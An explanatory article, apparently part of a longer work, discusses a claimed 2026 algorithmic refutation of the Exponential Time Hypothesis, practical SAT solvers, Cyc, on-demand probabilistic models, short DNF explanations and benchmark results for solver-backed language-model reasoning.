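The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found on 16 October 2026 without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, and both companies' models produced Lean proofs. The notation 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so for large enough problems it drops below any fixed fraction of *n*. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound, whose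 main part is

2 to the power *O*( *n* · log log *n* / √log *n* )

where *O* hides a constant factor. The fraction after *n* shrinks extremely slowly. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 for 65,536 letters and falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ letters, a number with 78 digits.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm gives no practical speed-up.

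Researchers had published many proofs that various problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Now that it has been refuted, those proofs no longer establish anything, although the problems may still be hard. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every search problem. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, where the best algorithm still takes roughly 2ⁿ time. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no benefit.

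P versus NP also remains open. It is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*³. An algorithm could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis and still be far slower than that. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow points out that if P equals NP, the algorithm might still be too slow to use, and if it doesn't, solvers may still work well on the problems people care about.

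Practical solvers often work well despite the amount of search required. Most use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one letter, works out what follows, and repeats until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible, adds an "or" statement that rules out that combination, and goes back to an earlier guess. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will "never beat" CDCL in practice.

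CDCL's reasoning amounts to resolution, so it needs exponentially many steps on the hardest puzzles about lamps in corridors, and the October result doesn't change that. A solver that can work out whether sums are odd or even handles the same puzzles easily, so the choice of solver can matter more than the size of the problem.

On the questions researchers use to test language models, search is rarely the slowest part. SymbolLKG, for example, spent nearly all its time on calls to the language model. In the experiments by Wang, Wei and colleagues, chain of thought took 266 minutes in total, Logic-LM 362 and SSR 435, so using a solver added a moderate amount of time. Planning a factory's deliveries would be a much harder test of the solver.

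### Supplying the rules and facts

A solver can use only the knowledge that someone has written down for it. The best-known attempt to write down enough is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff put everyday knowledge into logic by hand, including facts so obvious that books rarely mention them, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Entering millions of these rules and facts took more than a thousand person-years over several decades.

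Cyc found some commercial uses but never became the general reasoner that Lenat had hoped for. Size was part of the difficulty, but the staff also had to divide the knowledge into separate contexts, because a statement that is true in one setting is often false in another, as "vampires don't exist" is in a discussion of *Dracula*. Moxia's thousands of routes for mathematics problems required the same kind of labour on a smaller scale, although its programmer had the advantage of a subject with settled rules.

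A language model can now supply knowledge when a question calls for it. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, use one to write a small model of each new situation. For a story about a sports event, their system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the observations and questions into formal expressions, which may mention things that the program has not defined yet.
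2. It describes the background knowledge that seems relevant, and lists which factors depend on which.
3. It writes a probabilistic program, which is a program that can make random choices, to define everything the expressions mention.
4. Conventional software calculates how probable each answer is, given the observations.

At several stages the language model writes a number of candidates, a language model scores them, and the best one goes forward.

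Here is an invented example. A canoeist has just won a race, and the question is whether she is strong. The program might assume that half of all canoeists are strong, that strong ones win 80% of such races, and that the others win 40%. The probability that she is strong is then

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%

Now a spectator mentions that her opponent was ill. A fixed model with no variable for illness can't use this, but this system can write a new program that includes it. If anyone would beat a sick opponent 90% of the time, the win is no longer evidence, and the probability goes back to 50%.

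Wong and colleagues tested the system on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. For the hardest experiment, they asked participants for new considerations that would change their predictions, then added these remarks to the stories. The system's answers matched people's judgements better than a language model's did, whether or not the model used a chain of thought. This result fits the researchers' aim of modelling human thinking, but it doesn't show that the answers were right, because people and the system could make the same mistake.

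The method weakens the premise that the representation expresses the user's question. Let *A* be the answer, *Q* the question, *K* everything the reasoner knows, *K*′ the part it selects and *M* the small program. The method then assumes that

*P*(*A* | *M*) ≈ *P*(*A* | *Q*, *K*′) ≈ *P*(*A* | *Q*, *K*)

The software calculates the left-hand side, but nothing checks either approximation. If the language model leaves out illness, the answer will be misleading even though the calculation is sound. Cyc's staff chose each rule, while here nobody has reviewed the 80% and the 40%. The best defence is that both numbers are in the program, where a reader can see and dispute them.

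### Explanations short enough to read

A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be exact but far too long to read. *Interpretable DNFs* (IJCAI 2025) gives a precise result about a much simpler case, where a system makes yes-or-no decisions from yes-or-no features.

Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, count a set of features as an explanation if their values force the decision whatever the other features are. In the parcel example, "a driver is on duty and the car is working" forces a "yes", and "no courier, no van and no car" forces a "no". Every decision in this example has an explanation with at most three features.

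By one theorem, a single formula can describe a whole system if every decision the system makes has an explanation with at most *k* features. The formula lists at most *k*ᵏ combinations, each with at most *k* features, and any one combination is enough for a "yes". The limit of *k*ᵏ does not depend on how many features the system has.

The proof relies on any explanation of a "yes" disagreeing with any explanation of a "no" about some feature, since otherwise a single case could satisfy both. An explanation of a "no" has at most *k* features, and every combination in the "yes" list must contradict at least one of them. At least 1/*k* of the combinations therefore contradict the same feature, so they share a value for it. The same argument then applies within that group. After *k* rounds, at least 1/*k*ᵏ of the list shares *k* feature values, but no combination has more than *k*, so only one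 can be left. The list therefore has at most *k*ᵏ combinations.

| Features per explanation (*k*) | Most combinations needed (*k*ᵏ) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 |
| 4 | 256 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 6 | 46,656 |

Some systems need the full number of combinations. A person can easily read a five-feature explanation of one decision but is unlikely to check 3,125 combinations. So unless *k* is very small, short explanations of single decisions don't ensure that anyone can inspect the whole system.

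Keeping *k* small can also reduce accuracy. Cooper and colleagues compared decision trees limited to *k* questions on eleven datasets. On a dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, accuracy rose from 68.2% with two questions to 92.3% with six. On a diabetes dataset, it rose only from 77.0% to 77.4%. Overall, a new type of formula they designed was about as accurate as the trees.

Some decisions have no short explanation of this kind. For example, whether an even number of switches are on depends on every switch, so an explanation has to list them all. But Python can express the rule in one line, `sum(switches) % 2 == 0`. Using a richer formal language to shorten long formulas is the best answer to the difficulty of keeping explanations readable. This depends on finding the right concept, such as "even", and on the reader knowing it. Nobody has yet found such concepts for most of what a large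 network has learned.

### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

If a solver made a system less accurate, users would have to choose between good answers and faithful explanations. Wang, Wei and colleagues made one of the newest comparisons, using 200 problems from each of four datasets. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4, which later OpenAI models have overtaken.

| Dataset | Chain of thought, % | Chain of thought in formal logic, % | Logic-LM, % | SSR, % |
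|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 98.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ProofWriter | 87.1 | 78.4 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| FOLIO | 74.5 | 64.8 | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| LogicalDeduction | 76.6 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 90.0 |

Both systems with a solver did better than chain of thought on every dataset. Writing in formal logic without a solver made the model worse, as it had with older models.

The comparison probably overstates the solvers' advantage, because the models could output only 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 scored only 76.6% on LogicalDeduction with a chain of thought, far below older models' scores without a solver in the study by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, so it most likely reached the limit before it finished reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 similarly scored 72.5% on ProofWriter here, but had a nearly perfect score without a solver in the tests by Beiser and colleagues.

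These results are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that a solver helps a strong model with long deductions but makes little difference on short ones. The best 2026 model tested on *HyperLogic* also did far better on its hardest problems when it could run code. But a model with a code tool still writes the final answer itself, so that gain shows the value of calculation more than the value of faithful explanation.

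Structured reasoning can do worse than chain of thought on questions that don't suit a program. Faithful CoT did worse on general-knowledge questions, and Stein and colleagues found that Program of Thoughts slightly lowered accuracy on tasks such as understanding emotions. Forcing PIPS to write substantial code for such questions could also lower its accuracy.

Overall accuracy hides a further cost, because systems like SSR count answers that the solver did not compute. Wang, Wei and colleagues published the breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B. From their counts one can work out how a stricter system would have done if it had refused to answer whenever SSR fell back on a chain of thought:

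| Dataset | Chain of thought, % correct | Questions the solver answered, % | Correct when the solver answered, % | Correct solver answers, % of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 86.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| ProofWriter | 58.1 | 79.0 | 94.3 | 74.5 |
| FOLIO | 64.5 | 46.7 | 79.6 | 37.2 |
| LogicalDeduction | 63.2 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 62.0 |

The stricter system would have given more correct answers than chain of thought on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, and about as many on LogicalDeduction. On FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to ordinary writing, its answers would have been more reliable than chain of thought's, but it would have answered fewer than half of the questions. The translator, Qwen2.5-7B, is a small model, and a better one would leave fewer questions unanswered.
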